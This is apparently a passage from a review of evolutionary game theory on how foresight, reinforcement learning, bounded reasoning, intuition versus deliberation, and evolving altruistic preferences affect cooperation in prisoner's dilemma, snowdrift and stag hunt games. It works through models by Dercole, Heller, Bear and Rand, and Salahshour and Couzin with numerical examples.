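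Copiers fared much worse from the same start, because nobody copies an isolated cooperator with a negative payoff. When Dercole and colleagues simulated copiers who responded strongly to payoffs, cooperation disappeared at every r up to 5,000, except on a scale-free network where the first cooperators occupied the hubs and r was above 20. Part of this difference arises because cooperators in the copying model could not abstain.

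When 1% of players initially cooperated, doubling the average number of links from four to eight raised both thresholds, because one cooperating neighbour is then a smaller share of a player's neighbours. In the extreme case, a complete network, each defector starts with ten cooperators among its 999 neighbours, so under the long-horizon condition it switches to cooperation only if r is above 26.7.

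Starting with 50% cooperators lowered the thresholds and weakened the effects of density and horizon. Half of a typical defector's neighbours are then cooperators, however many neighbours it has, so the long-horizon condition is about r > 1.5 with either four or eight links.

Placing the first cooperators on hubs also helped moderately. A defector with two links, one of them to a cooperating hub, switches to cooperation if r is above 1.5 under the long-horizon condition. The hub loses payoff at first and would switch to defection if it reviewed its strategy too early, but many of its neighbours are likely to review before it does. A defecting hub is hard to convert. The best-connected player in the scale-free networks with an average of four links had about 82 neighbours, and if only one of them cooperated, it would need an r above 22 to switch to cooperation. When the first cooperators were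 placed at random, scale-free networks therefore needed a larger r for full cooperation than networks with similar numbers of links per player.

### What the planners take for granted

The players can choose only between conditional cooperation and constant defection. If r = 2, h = 3 and all four of a player's neighbours cooperate, the player expects 12 from cooperating throughout and 9.2 from defecting throughout. If it could plan each round separately, it would expect 16 from cooperating twice and then defecting, because its forecast ends before the neighbours can respond. It would defect in the third round if it carried out this plan, but would keep postponing the defection if it made a new plan after every round.

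The form of conditional cooperation also matters. *Direct Reciprocity and Model-Predictive Strategy Update Explain the Network Reciprocity* (Della Rossa, Dercole and Di Meglio, 2020) replaces abstention with tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then repeats its partner's last move. It also tests tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, and a new variant in which a player gives a second chance only immediately after switching from defection, and only to neighbours it believes are also conditional cooperators.

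The table gives the value of r above which a single conditional cooperator can start to spread when everyone has four neighbours. The tit-for-two-tats value assumes that this player does not review its strategy after the first round.

| Horizon h | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-two-tats | New variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

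With plain tit-for-tat, looking one round further can raise the threshold. A defector who switches to tit-for-tat cooperates while its tit-for-tat neighbours are still retaliating for its last defection. They then cooperate while it retaliates, and the two sides keep alternating. A forecast over an odd number of rounds therefore includes one more loss than gain. Even when tit-for-tat takes over the population, only about half of all moves are cooperative, and with h = 2 it cannot take over. Under the two forgiving strategies, a longer horizon always lowers the threshold, so the benefit of foresight depends partly on whether conditional cooperators can stop retaliating against one another.

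Players also know the update rate and the rules that cooperators follow. Dercole and colleagues added random errors of up to 50% to players' income forecasts. Cooperation then started to spread at lower values of r, because some defectors switched by mistake, but full cooperation required a larger r. A shared misconception would be more harmful than random errors, since everyone would defect if they all wrongly believed that cooperators never abstain.

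Making the choice itself noisy had a similar effect. At a noise level of K = 1, cooperation started more easily and the main results held. At K = 10, full cooperation required a larger r, and having more links now helped cooperation. More foresight and more precise choices are both forms of rationality, but in this model foresight helps cooperation get started, while precision makes it harder for cooperation to start.

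The assumption that neighbours will not change their strategies is reasonable only over short horizons. With δ = 0.05 and h = 5, each neighbour has a 23% chance of reviewing its strategy before the forecast ends. Dercole and colleagues therefore treat the infinite horizon as a mathematical convenience. The assumption can also make an isolated cooperator switch to defection too early, because it expects its neighbours to keep defecting even when r is high enough that they would soon cooperate. Predicting the neighbours' reviews might help cooperation by keeping such a player from switching.

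### Learning from one's own payoffs

Reinforcement learners don't need to know any of these rules. They try different actions and come to prefer those that have paid well. The most common method in this literature is Q-learning, which Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe in detail. A player keeps a score Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, such as the moves that both players made in the last round. It usually takes the action with the highest score and occasionally picks one at random. After earning a payoff π and arriving in a new situation s′, it updates the score of the action it took:

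$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

The learning rate α is the weight the player gives to its latest experience, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the future. A payoff t rounds away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one received now, so γ acts as a gradual version of the horizon h. With γ = 0, only the current payoff matters, as with h = 1. With γ = 0.9, a payoff ten rounds away still counts for 35% of its value. Unlike a planner, which works out the consequences of an action in advance, a Q-learner has to experience them before its scores reflect them.

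Zheng and colleagues discuss a study of two Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.2 and S = −0.2. The learners that cooperated most learned to play win-stay, lose-shift, which means repeating a move that earned 1 or more and changing it otherwise. If one of two such players defects once, it earns 1.2 instead of 1. Both then defect for one round, earn nothing, and return to cooperating. The defector gains 0.2 now and loses 1 in the next round, so defecting lowers its discounted total if the discount factor γ is above 0.2.

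Even with enough foresight, learning too fast can end cooperation. Suppose γ = 0.9 and both players have learned the correct scores for win-stay, lose-shift. After mutual cooperation, cooperating again has a score of 10 and defecting has a score of 9.3. Now one player defects at random. The other earns −0.2 and expects mutual defection in the next round, so it values having cooperated this time at only 7.9. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, its score for cooperating falls to 9.79, and it still prefers to cooperate once mutual cooperation has resumed. With α = 0.9, the score falls to 8.11, and it prefers to defect. In this example, one random defection is enough to make the other player prefer defecting whenever the learning rate is above one-third.

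In the two-player study, cooperation was also high when players learned slowly and valued the future, and it disappeared when they learned too fast. Slow learners sustained some cooperation even when short-sighted, which planners with h = 1 never do. Foresight can make cooperation worthwhile without guaranteeing that learners will settle on it. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) therefore predicts when two learners will cooperate from the stability of the points where their scores are expected to stop changing.

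Larger populations also cooperate more when players value the future. In the lattice simulations of *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), cooperation was negligible for every neighbourhood size when γ was 0.7 or lower. In the model of *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), where players' reputations influence what they learn, raising γ also greatly increased cooperation when α was 0.1. However, raising α with γ at 0.9 took the population from high cooperation to full defection.

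In the lattice study, however, faster learning (a higher α) reduced peak cooperation in small neighbourhoods but increased it in large ones. Players with large neighbourhoods face many different situations and meet each one rarely, so slow learners may not get enough practice. Planners don't have this problem, because they can evaluate a situation they have never met.

Zheng and colleagues also describe a direct comparison between Q-learning and copying in a public goods game on a lattice. Q-learners began to cooperate at a much lower multiplication factor than players who copied others using the Fermi rule. The Q-learners based their choices on whether cooperators or defectors were more common around them, so they differed from the copiers in what they knew as well as in how they learned.

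Learners can discover something like abstention for themselves. In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren and Zeng (2024) let players on a four-neighbour lattice choose which neighbours to play with as well as whether to cooperate. Using neural networks to estimate their scores, the players learned to prefer cooperative neighbours and avoid defectors, and they cooperated more than copiers did. Longer memories of past rounds made learning more efficient.

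These players' rewards reflected both their own payoffs and how well the action they had not chosen was doing across the population. The game had S = 0, so a cooperator lost nothing directly by playing with a defector. Its reasons for avoiding defectors must have come from later consequences or from the comparison built into its rewards.

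## Short foresight and costly deliberation

Dercole and colleagues' planners cooperate because they always have future cooperation to lose. If players know when their game will end, foresight can lead them to defect. Suppose two players both know they will play exactly 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In round 100, neither has future cooperation to lose, so both defect. In round 99, each expects the other to defect in round 100 whatever happens now, so cooperating cannot earn a later reward, and both defect again. The same argument applies to every earlier round. Each player earns 0, whereas each would have earned 100 if both had always cooperated.

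Economists call this reasoning backward induction. Each step removes one more round of cooperation, so players who stop after a few steps still cooperate for most of the game. *Three steps ahead* (Heller, 2015) cites experiments by Selten and Stoecker in which people playing ten rounds usually began to defect only in the last four.

The full argument also requires common knowledge of rationality, a condition that is easily broken. Each player must know that the other is rational, know that the other knows this, and so on without end.

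### Doubts about the partner, and strategies that cannot count

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that the backward-induction argument for defection can fail if one player slightly doubts that the other is rational. In their model, one player, Ann, thinks there is a small probability θ that the other, Bob, can only play tit-for-tat, and otherwise expects him to be rational.

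With T = 1.5, S = −1, θ = 10% and 100 rounds to go, Ann can expect at least 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1 = 9.1 if she cooperates until Bob first defects, because she earns 100 against a tit-for-tat player and loses at most 1 against a rational one. If she defects throughout, she earns at most 1.5, because Bob will defect from the next round on.

A rational Bob has a good reason to imitate tit-for-tat. If he defects without provocation, Ann learns that he is rational, and backward induction applies to all the remaining rounds. He gains at most 1.5 at once and nothing afterwards. Kreps and colleagues proved that he sticks to tit-for-tat as long as the number of rounds left exceeds

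$$2 + \frac{2T-4S}{\theta}.$$

This bound is 72 in the example, and 702 if Ann's doubt is only 1%. It does not depend on the length of the game, so in a long enough game the players cooperate most of the time. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, and they expect much less defection than the bounds allow.

Doubt about what the other player knows can also sustain cooperation. Bob may be rational and Ann may know it, but if Bob isn't sure that she knows, he still imitates tit-for-tat and she plays along. Common knowledge of rationality destroys cooperation here, but two perfectly rational players can cooperate without it.

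The kind of doubt matters, though. If the players merely suspect each other of enjoying mutual cooperation so much that T is below 1, as in a stag hunt, cooperation is possible only when both have this suspicion. Even then, constant defection remains an equilibrium. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the tit-for-tat version with people and judged it a good predictive model.

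Abraham Neyman found a solution that involves no doubt. In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), players maximise their payoffs and know everything about the game, but the complexity of their strategies is limited. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman treats a strategy as a simple machine and measures its complexity by its number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the partner's move determines which state comes next. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

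Counting rounds requires many more states. Against a partner who always cooperates, a machine needs 100 states to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the 100th, because a machine that returns to an earlier state repeats what it did before. Suppose machines are limited to 99 states and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. The latest round in which either player could plan a first defection is round 99. With T = 1.5, that would earn 98 + 1.5 = 99.5, less than the 100 from cooperating throughout, so neither player gains by changing its strategy.

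This simple argument fails once players can count to 100. Neyman's later paper *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* reports the stronger result that cooperation remains possible in very long games even if only one of the two players has a limited number of states, and even if that limit grows as fast as the square of the number of rounds, or any other power of it. His *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that players can also cooperate when the number of rounds is very nearly, but not quite, common knowledge.

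These results show that cooperation can be an equilibrium when players have limits or doubts, but not why a population would keep its limits. If everyone starts defecting two rounds before the end, a player who starts three rounds before the end does better, and once everyone does that, starting four rounds before is better still. In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) simulated populations playing such a game and found that exploiters eventually wiped out cooperation, though partial cooperation could last a long time first. He attributed the success of cooperation in Robert Axelrod's simulation to its restricted set of strategies, which left no equilibrium of pure defection.

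### Looking one step ahead or three

Heller's model explains how this race towards longer foresight can stop. Each player has a foresight level k and learns when the game will end once k rounds remain. Until then, players know only that each round has a small chance of being among the last, and they play win-stay, lose-shift, so everyone cooperates. The foresight level k differs from the horizon h in the network model, where players don't foresee an end to the game.

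The payoffs are those of a donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of r. (Heller adds 1 to every payoff, which changes nothing.) Before the game starts, each player learns its partner's foresight with probability p, perhaps from the partner's past behaviour. Successful types become more common over time.

If p is neither too low nor too high, a stable population contains two types. One-step players defect only in the last round. Three-step players defect in the last two rounds, or in the last three if they recognise their partner as another three-step player. The two types earn different amounts only in the third-last and second-last rounds. The table gives the row player's total for those two rounds when r = 5, p = 0.5 and no payoff is deducted for foresight.

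| | One-step partner | Three-step partner |
|---|---|---|
| **One-step player** | 8 | 3 |
| **Three-step player** | 9 | 2 |

Against a one-step partner, the three-step player gains 1 by defecting in the second-last round. Against a three-step partner, having less foresight is better. A one-step player loses 1 in the second-last round, but its partner has no reason to defect before then, so they cooperate in the third-last round and earn 4 each. Two three-step players cooperate in that round only if neither recognises the other. Short foresight therefore works as a commitment, because a partner can safely cooperate for one more round with a player who does not yet foresee the end of the game.

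Each type does better when it is rare, as in a snowdrift game, so the population settles at a mixture. The share of three-step players is

$$\frac{1}{p(r-1)},$$

which is one-half in this example. Both types then average 5.5. If everyone had one-step foresight, they would average 8, so the additional foresight leaves the whole population worse off.

Two-step players cannot invade. They exploit one-step players just as well, but average only 5.25 because three-step players who recognise them defect a round earlier. Players with four or more steps gain nothing from the extra foresight. Suppose a four-step player recognises a three-step partner with four rounds to go. If it defects now, it earns 5 and then nothing. If it waits, it earns 4 now and has a 50% chance of earning another 5 in the next round, because the partner may not have recognised it. Waiting has an expected payoff of 6.5, so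 the four-step player waits. If extra foresight does not reduce their payoffs, such players can persist, but they behave the same way as three-step players.

If p rises to 0.9, the four-step player has only a 10% chance of going unrecognised, so waiting is worth 4.5 and the player defects at once. Five-step players then have the same reason to defect a round before that, and the race to defect earlier resumes. The upper limit on p is (r − 1)/r, or 0.8 when r = 5.

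If p is too low, three-step players seldom recognise one another, so short foresight brings little advantage and the share of one-step players shrinks. At p = 0.3, they would make up only 17% of the population. A three-step player who cannot identify its partner would then lose about 0.17 on average by waiting until the second-last round to defect, since waiting gains 4 against a one-step partner but loses 1 against a three-step one. It therefore defects a round earlier, and the mixture cannot last. The lower limit on p is r/(r − 1)², which is 0.31 when r = 5. A mixture is possible only when r is above about 3.15. The range of p that allows one widens quickly after that, and at r = 10 it runs from 0.12 to 0.9.

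Heller proved that for r above 3, this mixture is the only stable outcome in which players start by cooperating and keep doing so while the end is far off. No such outcome exists when p is outside the limits. Constant defection is also stable, but only barely in long games. With r = 5 and a 1% chance that the game ends in each round, cooperators who play win-stay, lose-shift can invade once they make up 0.25% of the population.

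The mechanism depends on players having some genuine evidence of their partners' foresight. If players could fake short foresight without effort, everyone would defect in every round. Heller sketches a version in which deceiving others and detecting deception both take effort, and the mixture survives in that version.

Heller's players could have chosen any foresight, whereas other models assume that foresight is short. In *Learning by (limited) forward looking players* (Mengel, 2014), random pairs play finitely repeated games. Players form beliefs from what others did in the past, then choose the best reply looking k periods ahead. Under certain conditions, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is the only stochastically stable outcome, although neither fully rational players nor myopic learners would sustain it. As in experiments, cooperation collapses near the end of a game and recovers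 when a new game starts. When myopic and forward-looking players mix, either type can earn more, depending on the payoffs and other parameters.

### Shallow and optimistic reasoners

Limits on reasoning can also survive when players don't recognise each other's limits. The evidence comes from a level-k model of the centipede game in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*. Two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or to pass. The pot starts at 0.5, doubles with each step, and reaches 16 by the last decision of the six-step version. Passing is a form of cooperation because it risks a loss to make a larger joint gain possible. By backward induction, the first player should take at once.

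Some players in the model do exactly that. Others don't reason about their partner (k = 0) and aim for their own largest payoff, which means passing until the last step. The rest reason to various depths and make errors, which can be unbiased or can lead them to expect the game to last longer or end sooner.

The researchers set the error rate by fitting the model to experiments. One experiment gave a rate of about 0.19. In a calculation restricted to the three most common strategies, with the selection strength fitted to the same data, 60% of players became optimistic level-1 reasoners and 40% became non-reasoners. Under stronger selection, optimistic level-1 reasoners took over completely. Another experiment gave an error rate of about 0.06. At that rate, 60% to 68% of players reasoned at level 2 under strong selection, and more than 60% of the population was optimistic.

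Reasoning levels 4 and 5 disappeared as selection grew stronger, although deeper reasoning carried no penalty. Each step of reasoning builds on the one before, so errors accumulate. Players who took at once never invaded. In an earlier model by David Rand and Martin Nowak, where players had fixed plans and made no reasoning errors, taking at once won under strong selection. Shallow reasoning therefore depends on reasoning errors to survive. Longer games also favour the optimists, because the later payoffs are much larger.

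The same research group had earlier found that moderate reasoning depth evolved together with optimism in a model where all players reasoned and erred in the same way. Tom Lenaerts and colleagues have a paper on this theme in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop collection edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026).

### Paying to find out which game it is

In the models so far, players know what game they are playing. Adam Bear and Rand asked in 2016 what happens if finding out takes effort. *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) restates and extends their model.

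A share q of encounters start a long relationship, and the rest are one-shot. A one-shot encounter is a donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4. In a repeated encounter, two players who both cooperate earn 3 each. If either defects, both earn 0, because the other soon stops cooperating and the first round has little effect on their payoffs.

A player acting on intuition responds the same way in both kinds of encounter. A player who deliberates learns which kind it is, but loses a random amount of payoff between 0 and 1, drawn afresh each time. Each player has a maximum loss it will accept, and acts on intuition when the loss would be greater. Selection acts on this maximum, the intuitive response and what players do after deliberating.

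Suppose everyone else cooperates by intuition. A player who does the same gains 3 in repeated encounters and loses 1 in one-shot ones, so cooperating is the better intuitive response if 3q > 1 − q, or q > 1/4. (In general, q must exceed the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit.) Deliberation helps this player only by avoiding the loss of 1 in one-shot encounters. This saves 1 − q on average, so the player deliberates whenever the cost of deliberating is below 1 − q. Bear and colleagues call such players dual-process cooperators.

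In a population of defectors, knowing that an encounter is repeated doesn't help, because the partner will defect anyway. Intuitive defectors therefore never deliberate, and they are stable at every q. When q is above 1/4, both populations are stable, and Bear and colleagues choose between them by risk dominance, which favors the strategy that earns more in an even mixture of the two. A dual-process cooperator deliberates in a share 1 − q of its encounters, at an average cost of (1 − q)²/2 per encounter, and the payoffs follow from this.

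| | Against a dual-process cooperator | Against an intuitive defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Dual-process cooperator** | 3q + 3q(1 − q) − (1 − q)²/2 | −q(1 − q) − (1 − q)²/2 |
| **Intuitive defector** | 4q(1 − q) | 0 |

Adding up each row gives the cooperators the higher total if q² + 3q > 1, or q above about 0.30, which matches the switch that Bear and colleagues report. Just above this threshold, players deliberate in 70% of encounters and cooperate in 30% of the one-shot ones. At q = 0.8, they deliberate in 20% and cooperate in 80% of the one-shot ones. They cooperate in every repeated encounter whether or not they deliberate, so deliberation only reduces their cooperation.

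Yet the ability to deliberate also helps cooperation become established. If players had only intuition, the same comparison would favour cooperators when 3 − (1 − q) > 4(1 − q), or q > 0.4. When q is between 0.30 and 0.4, cooperation wins only because cooperators can sometimes avoid being exploited in one-shot encounters.

The 2017 extension makes both intuition and deliberation less extreme. Suppose deliberation identifies the encounter correctly only 90% of the time. A mistake in a repeated encounter lowers the player's payoff by 3, while a correct judgement in a one-shot encounter raises it by only 1. If encounters are repeated with probability q and nobody else deliberates, deliberating changes a player's expected payoff by 0.9(1 − q) − 0.1 × 3q, which is negative when q is above 0.75. Players then stop deliberating and cooperate in every encounter. A larger benefit from cooperation increases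 the loss from mistakes in repeated encounters, so it increases cooperation in one-shot encounters too.

Intuition can also respond to a cue about whether an encounter is repeated. If the cue is right 75% of the time, selection may favour players who follow it by intuition and sometimes deliberate. Their deliberation increases cooperation in repeated encounters that the cue misidentified as one-shot, while still reducing it in one-shot encounters. But when repeated encounters are common enough, selection favours players who ignore the cue, even though intuition can use it at no cost. At q = 0.6, an encounter that the cue marks as one-shot still has a one-third chance of being repeated. If the partner cooperates in repeated encounters, cooperating then has an expected gain of 1 and an expected cost of 0.67.

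### When deliberation leads to cooperation

Bear and Rand's results include no players who defect by intuition but switch to cooperation when they discover that an encounter is repeated. Such dual-process defectors fail because deliberation is useful to them only if their partners deliberate too. If partners do so in a share s of encounters, deliberation is worth 3qs. When deliberating lowers a player's payoff by an amount spread evenly between 0 and 1, players who deliberate whenever that amount is at most 3qs do so in a share 3qs of encounters. If q is below 1/3, this share is less than s, so deliberation dies out and only intuitive defectors remain. If q is above 1/3, deliberation spreads until everyone deliberates and cooperates in repeated encounters, which makes cooperation the better intuitive response.

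Jagau and van Veelen objected in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) that this outcome depends on the even spread of costs. With other distributions, dual-process defectors, who cooperate only when they deliberate, can evolve. For example, if deliberation costs 0.01 half the time and 1 the other half, with q = 0.3, and partners deliberate only at the lower cost, then deliberating is worth 3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.45. This exceeds the lower cost but not the higher one, so each player still deliberates in half of all encounters. Cooperating by intuition would gain the same 0.45 but lose 0.7 in one-shot encounters, so defection remains the better intuitive response.

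In theory, then, deliberation can work in either direction, and experiments are needed to show which is more common among people. Rand's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* pooled 67 studies, with 17,647 participants, that had pushed people towards intuition or deliberation. According to Bear and colleagues, the results support their model because people relying on intuition cooperated more in one-shot dilemmas, while the way people thought made no difference where cooperating could be in a player's own interest. A large replication across several laboratories later raised doubts about the effect of time pressure, a common way to induce intuition. But two-thirds of the participants under time pressure missed the deadline, so the replication did not cleanly test that effect.

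### Few neighbours or many

In 2018, Mohsen Mosleh and Rand applied the dual-process model to networks of 100 players who copied successful neighbours by the death–birth rule. The same two strategies won as in a well-mixed population, but when players had fewer neighbours, the dual-process cooperators took over at a lower share of repeated encounters and deliberated less.

Both effects come from the clusters that copying creates. Players who deliberate and defect in one-shot encounters tend to have neighbours who do the same, so they find fewer people to exploit and gain less from deliberating. When each player had two neighbours, players cooperated even if all encounters were one-shot. This agrees with the rule that r must exceed the number of neighbours, since r was 4.

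*Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning* (Mastrandrea, Boncinelli and Bilancini, 2024) keeps this model but has players learn from their own payoffs instead of copying others. After each round, a player compares its average earnings from cooperating and from defecting, separately for intuition and for each kind of encounter it identified by deliberating. It then raises the corresponding probability of cooperating by 0.1 if cooperating earned more, or lowers it by 0.1 if defecting did. It adjusts the highest deliberation cost it will accept in a similar way. Players occasionally adjust in the wrong direction.

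Players still switched from intuitive defection to dual-process cooperation as repeated encounters became more common, but the effect of having more neighbours reversed. Players with many neighbours now switched at a lower share of repeated encounters, while those with only two didn't switch until more than half of encounters were repeated. When repeated encounters were rare, players cooperated by intuition only about 10% of the time, however few neighbours they had.

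Mastrandrea and colleagues leave the reason to future research, but it may lie in the learning rule. Suppose nearly all of a player's neighbours cooperate, and the player has two encounters in a round, cooperating by intuition in one and defecting in the other. Cooperating earns 3. Defecting earns 4 if that encounter is one-shot and 0 if it is repeated. Because the adjustment is always 0.1, whether defection wins by 1 or loses by 3, the player learns to cooperate only if more than half of encounters are repeated.

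A player with many neighbours averages over many encounters before it adjusts, so it learns more accurately what each action is worth. In this game, that accuracy favours cooperation, because defecting earns about 4(1 − q) on average, which is less than 3 if q is above 1/4.

The learners also deliberated more, and at almost every share of repeated encounters they were willing to give up about twice as much payoff to do so as the copiers were. More deliberation increased cooperation when repeated encounters were rare, because players then defected by intuition, and reduced it when repeated encounters were common, because they then cooperated by intuition.

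## Rational players whose preferences evolve

The rational players described so far pursue their own material payoffs. But a player can choose consistently and still care about other things, such as what its partner earns. In the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992, players inherit preferences and choose rationally according to them, while material payoffs determine which preferences spread.

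*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) explains why selection need not remove players who care about others when players can see each other's preferences. Caring about others directly lowers a player's payoff, but it also affects that payoff indirectly, because partners who notice it may behave differently. A very small departure from maximising one's own payoff has almost no direct effect, so even a slight improvement in how partners behave can outweigh the loss. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) found in *What to maximize if you must* that some distortion of a player's payoffs is beneficial in almost every game.

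### Four types of player

Salahshour and Couzin give each player an altruism trait δ between 0 and 1. Its subjective payoff is a weighted average of what it earns and what its partner earns:

$$U = (1-\delta)\,\pi_{\text{own}} + \delta\,\pi_{\text{partner}}.$$

Players know each other's δ and play a Nash equilibrium of the game as they see it. Their material payoffs then determine how many offspring inherit their δ.

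If the partner cooperates, a player's subjective payoff is R from cooperating and (1 − δ)T + δS from defecting. It therefore prefers to cooperate if

$$\delta > \delta_C = \frac{T-R}{T-S}.$$

If the partner defects, the player gets (1 − δ)S + δT from cooperating and P from defecting, so it prefers to cooperate if

$$\delta > \delta_D = \frac{P-S}{T-S}.$$

These two thresholds divide players into four types.

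| | δ below δ_D | δ above δ_D |
|---|---|---|
| **δ above δ_C** | Conditional cooperator: matches its partner's move | Unconditional cooperator |
| **δ below δ_C** | Unconditional defector | Conditional defector: does the opposite of its partner |

Conditional cooperators can exist only if δ_C is below δ_D, so T − R must be smaller than P − S. In other words, a player must gain less by exploiting a cooperator than it loses by cooperating with a defector. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, δ_D is 0.2 and δ_C is (5 − R)/5, so R must exceed 4.

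With R = 4.5, conditional cooperators have altruism δ between 0.1 and 0.2. A player with δ = 0.15 values exploiting a cooperator at 4.25, less than the 4.5 from mutual cooperation, and values being exploited at 0.75, less than the 1 from mutual defection. Two such players are therefore in a stag hunt, even though the material payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

### Why altruism pays in the prisoner's dilemma

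The table gives the row player's material payoffs when R = 4.5 and conditional cooperators have δ = 0.15.

| | Unconditional defector | Conditional cooperator | Unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional defector** | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 1 | 2.63 | 4.5 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The 2.63 reflects an assumption about how two conditional cooperators play. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria for them, but Salahshour and Couzin have players use the mixed equilibrium whenever there is one, so each cooperates half the time.

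Conditional cooperators can invade a population of defectors because they earn as much as defectors do against defectors, and more when they meet each other. Unconditional cooperators can then replace the conditional ones, because all the remaining players cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. Defectors can then invade, since they earn 5 from unconditional cooperators, and the cycle starts again.

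The simulations began with 10,000 selfish players (δ = 0), and one offspring in 1,000 received a random δ. When R was below 4, defectors dominated. Conditional defectors were possible but did not evolve, because defectors earned more. When R was above 4, altruism spread, cooperation reached a high level, and the three types rose and fell in turn. Unconditional cooperators became more common as R increased.

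Rational players whose preferences evolve do not solve all the known strategic problems of two-player, two-strategy games, although Salahshour and Couzin write that they do. Their own results for R below 4 contradict that claim, and so does the donation game. In the donation game, T − R and P − S both equal the cost of cooperating, so the two thresholds coincide at 1/(r + 1). Players below that level always defect and players above it always cooperate, so there are no conditional cooperators, however large r is. Nowak and May's payoffs also rule out conditional cooperators, because P − S is zero.

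### Snowdrift games and stag hunts

The stag hunt simulations used R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T below 3. With these payoffs, every player is willing to cooperate with a cooperator, so δ matters only against a defector. Unconditional cooperators, whose δ is above 1/T, always earn 3, while pairs of conditional cooperators sometimes fail to coordinate. Unconditional cooperators therefore took over, even though everyone started out selfish. When Salahshour and Couzin raised T above 3, the game became a prisoner's dilemma, but cooperators still dominated until T passed 4.

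The snowdrift simulations used T = 5, S = 1 and P = 0. Full cooperation evolved here too, with altruism settling close to δ_C, which is 0.5 when R = 3. This happened because each player's probability of cooperating in the mixed equilibrium depends on its partner's preferences. When both players are below the threshold, one with altruism δ receives cooperation with probability (1 + 4δ)/3, so a selfish player receives it a third of the time and a player just below 0.5 almost always. A player above 0.5 always cooperates, so a selfish partner can exploit it.

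This result depends on players using mixed strategies. When Salahshour and Couzin had them play pure equilibria instead, conditional defectors evolved, and one player in each pair cooperated while the other defected, so half the population cooperated. The players may be no worse off, though, because each pair earns 6 in total, which is as much as two cooperators earn when R = 3 and more than they earn when R is lower. Results for the other two games were similar with mixed or pure equilibria.

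Salahshour and Couzin found similar outcomes on a four-neighbour lattice and in a well-mixed population. In the prisoner's dilemma, the lattice had slightly more cooperation, fewer defectors and weaker cycles. A version of the replicator equation with mutation predicted the results closely, even though it ignores the lattice.

They attribute this to rational choice, which should not depend on population structure. That can't be the full explanation, because altruism spreads across the lattice as players copy successful neighbours, the same process that makes structure so important for simple players. More likely, clustering helps cooperators mainly by directing their help to one another, and players who can recognise defectors already do this without clusters.

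### A comparison that changes two things

Salahshour and Couzin also compared their rational players with simple ones on the same lattice. Each simple player inherited either cooperation or defection and played it against everyone. The simple players relied on network reciprocity, and in the prisoner's dilemma they cooperated under only one of the two reproduction rules tested. The rational players cooperated more in all three games.

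But the rational players knew how altruistic their partners were, and the simple players did not. Salahshour and Couzin acknowledge this difference in their methods section. They chose to compare their model with a standard model of network reciprocity, and agree that a comparison with models based on recognition would have required giving both kinds of player that ability.

Suppose simple players could also recognise types, and some inherited a fixed rule to cooperate with everyone except unconditional defectors. With R = 4.5, they would earn 1 against defectors and 4.5 against each other and against unconditional cooperators. In every pairing, they would earn at least as much as the rational conditional cooperators, without having to calculate anything. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that rational choice increases cooperation. Rationality does add flexibility, because players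 with the same kind of trait can work out what to do in all three games, whereas a fixed rule may suit only one.

In earlier models, rational players with certain concerns for others were evolutionarily stable against other rational players. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* shows that these players are no longer the only stable ones once the model also includes players committed to a fixed action.

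### When players cannot see each other's preferences

The opposite test keeps the players rational but hides their preferences. Suppose everyone has δ = 0.15 in the game with R = 4.5. A player who can't tell partners apart cooperates if it expects more than half of them to cooperate, so full cooperation is an equilibrium.

A few selfish players now appear. They earn 5 from each cooperator, while the altruists earn 4.5, so the selfish players spread. Once they make up more than half the population, the altruists defect too. Everyone then earns 1, so neither type has an advantage any longer.

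Ely and Yilankaya (2001), in *Nash equilibrium and the evolution of preferences*, proved a general version of this result. When selection depends only on the material payoffs from players' actions, the population's overall behaviour must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. This does not restrict players' preferences, so altruists can remain in a population of defectors as long as they also defect.

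The outcome depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, only defection can last. In the snowdrift game with R = 3, cooperation falls from 100% to the mixed equilibrium of one-third. In the stag hunt, either full cooperation or full defection can last.

Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, studied players who interact in subgroups and reached a similar conclusion about preferences. When players cannot see each other's preferences, selfish preferences can resist small invasions in essentially any standard setting, and in many settings they prevail from any starting mix. Both results require many subgroups. Small populations can favour spite, because a player who harms its rivals improves its relative position.

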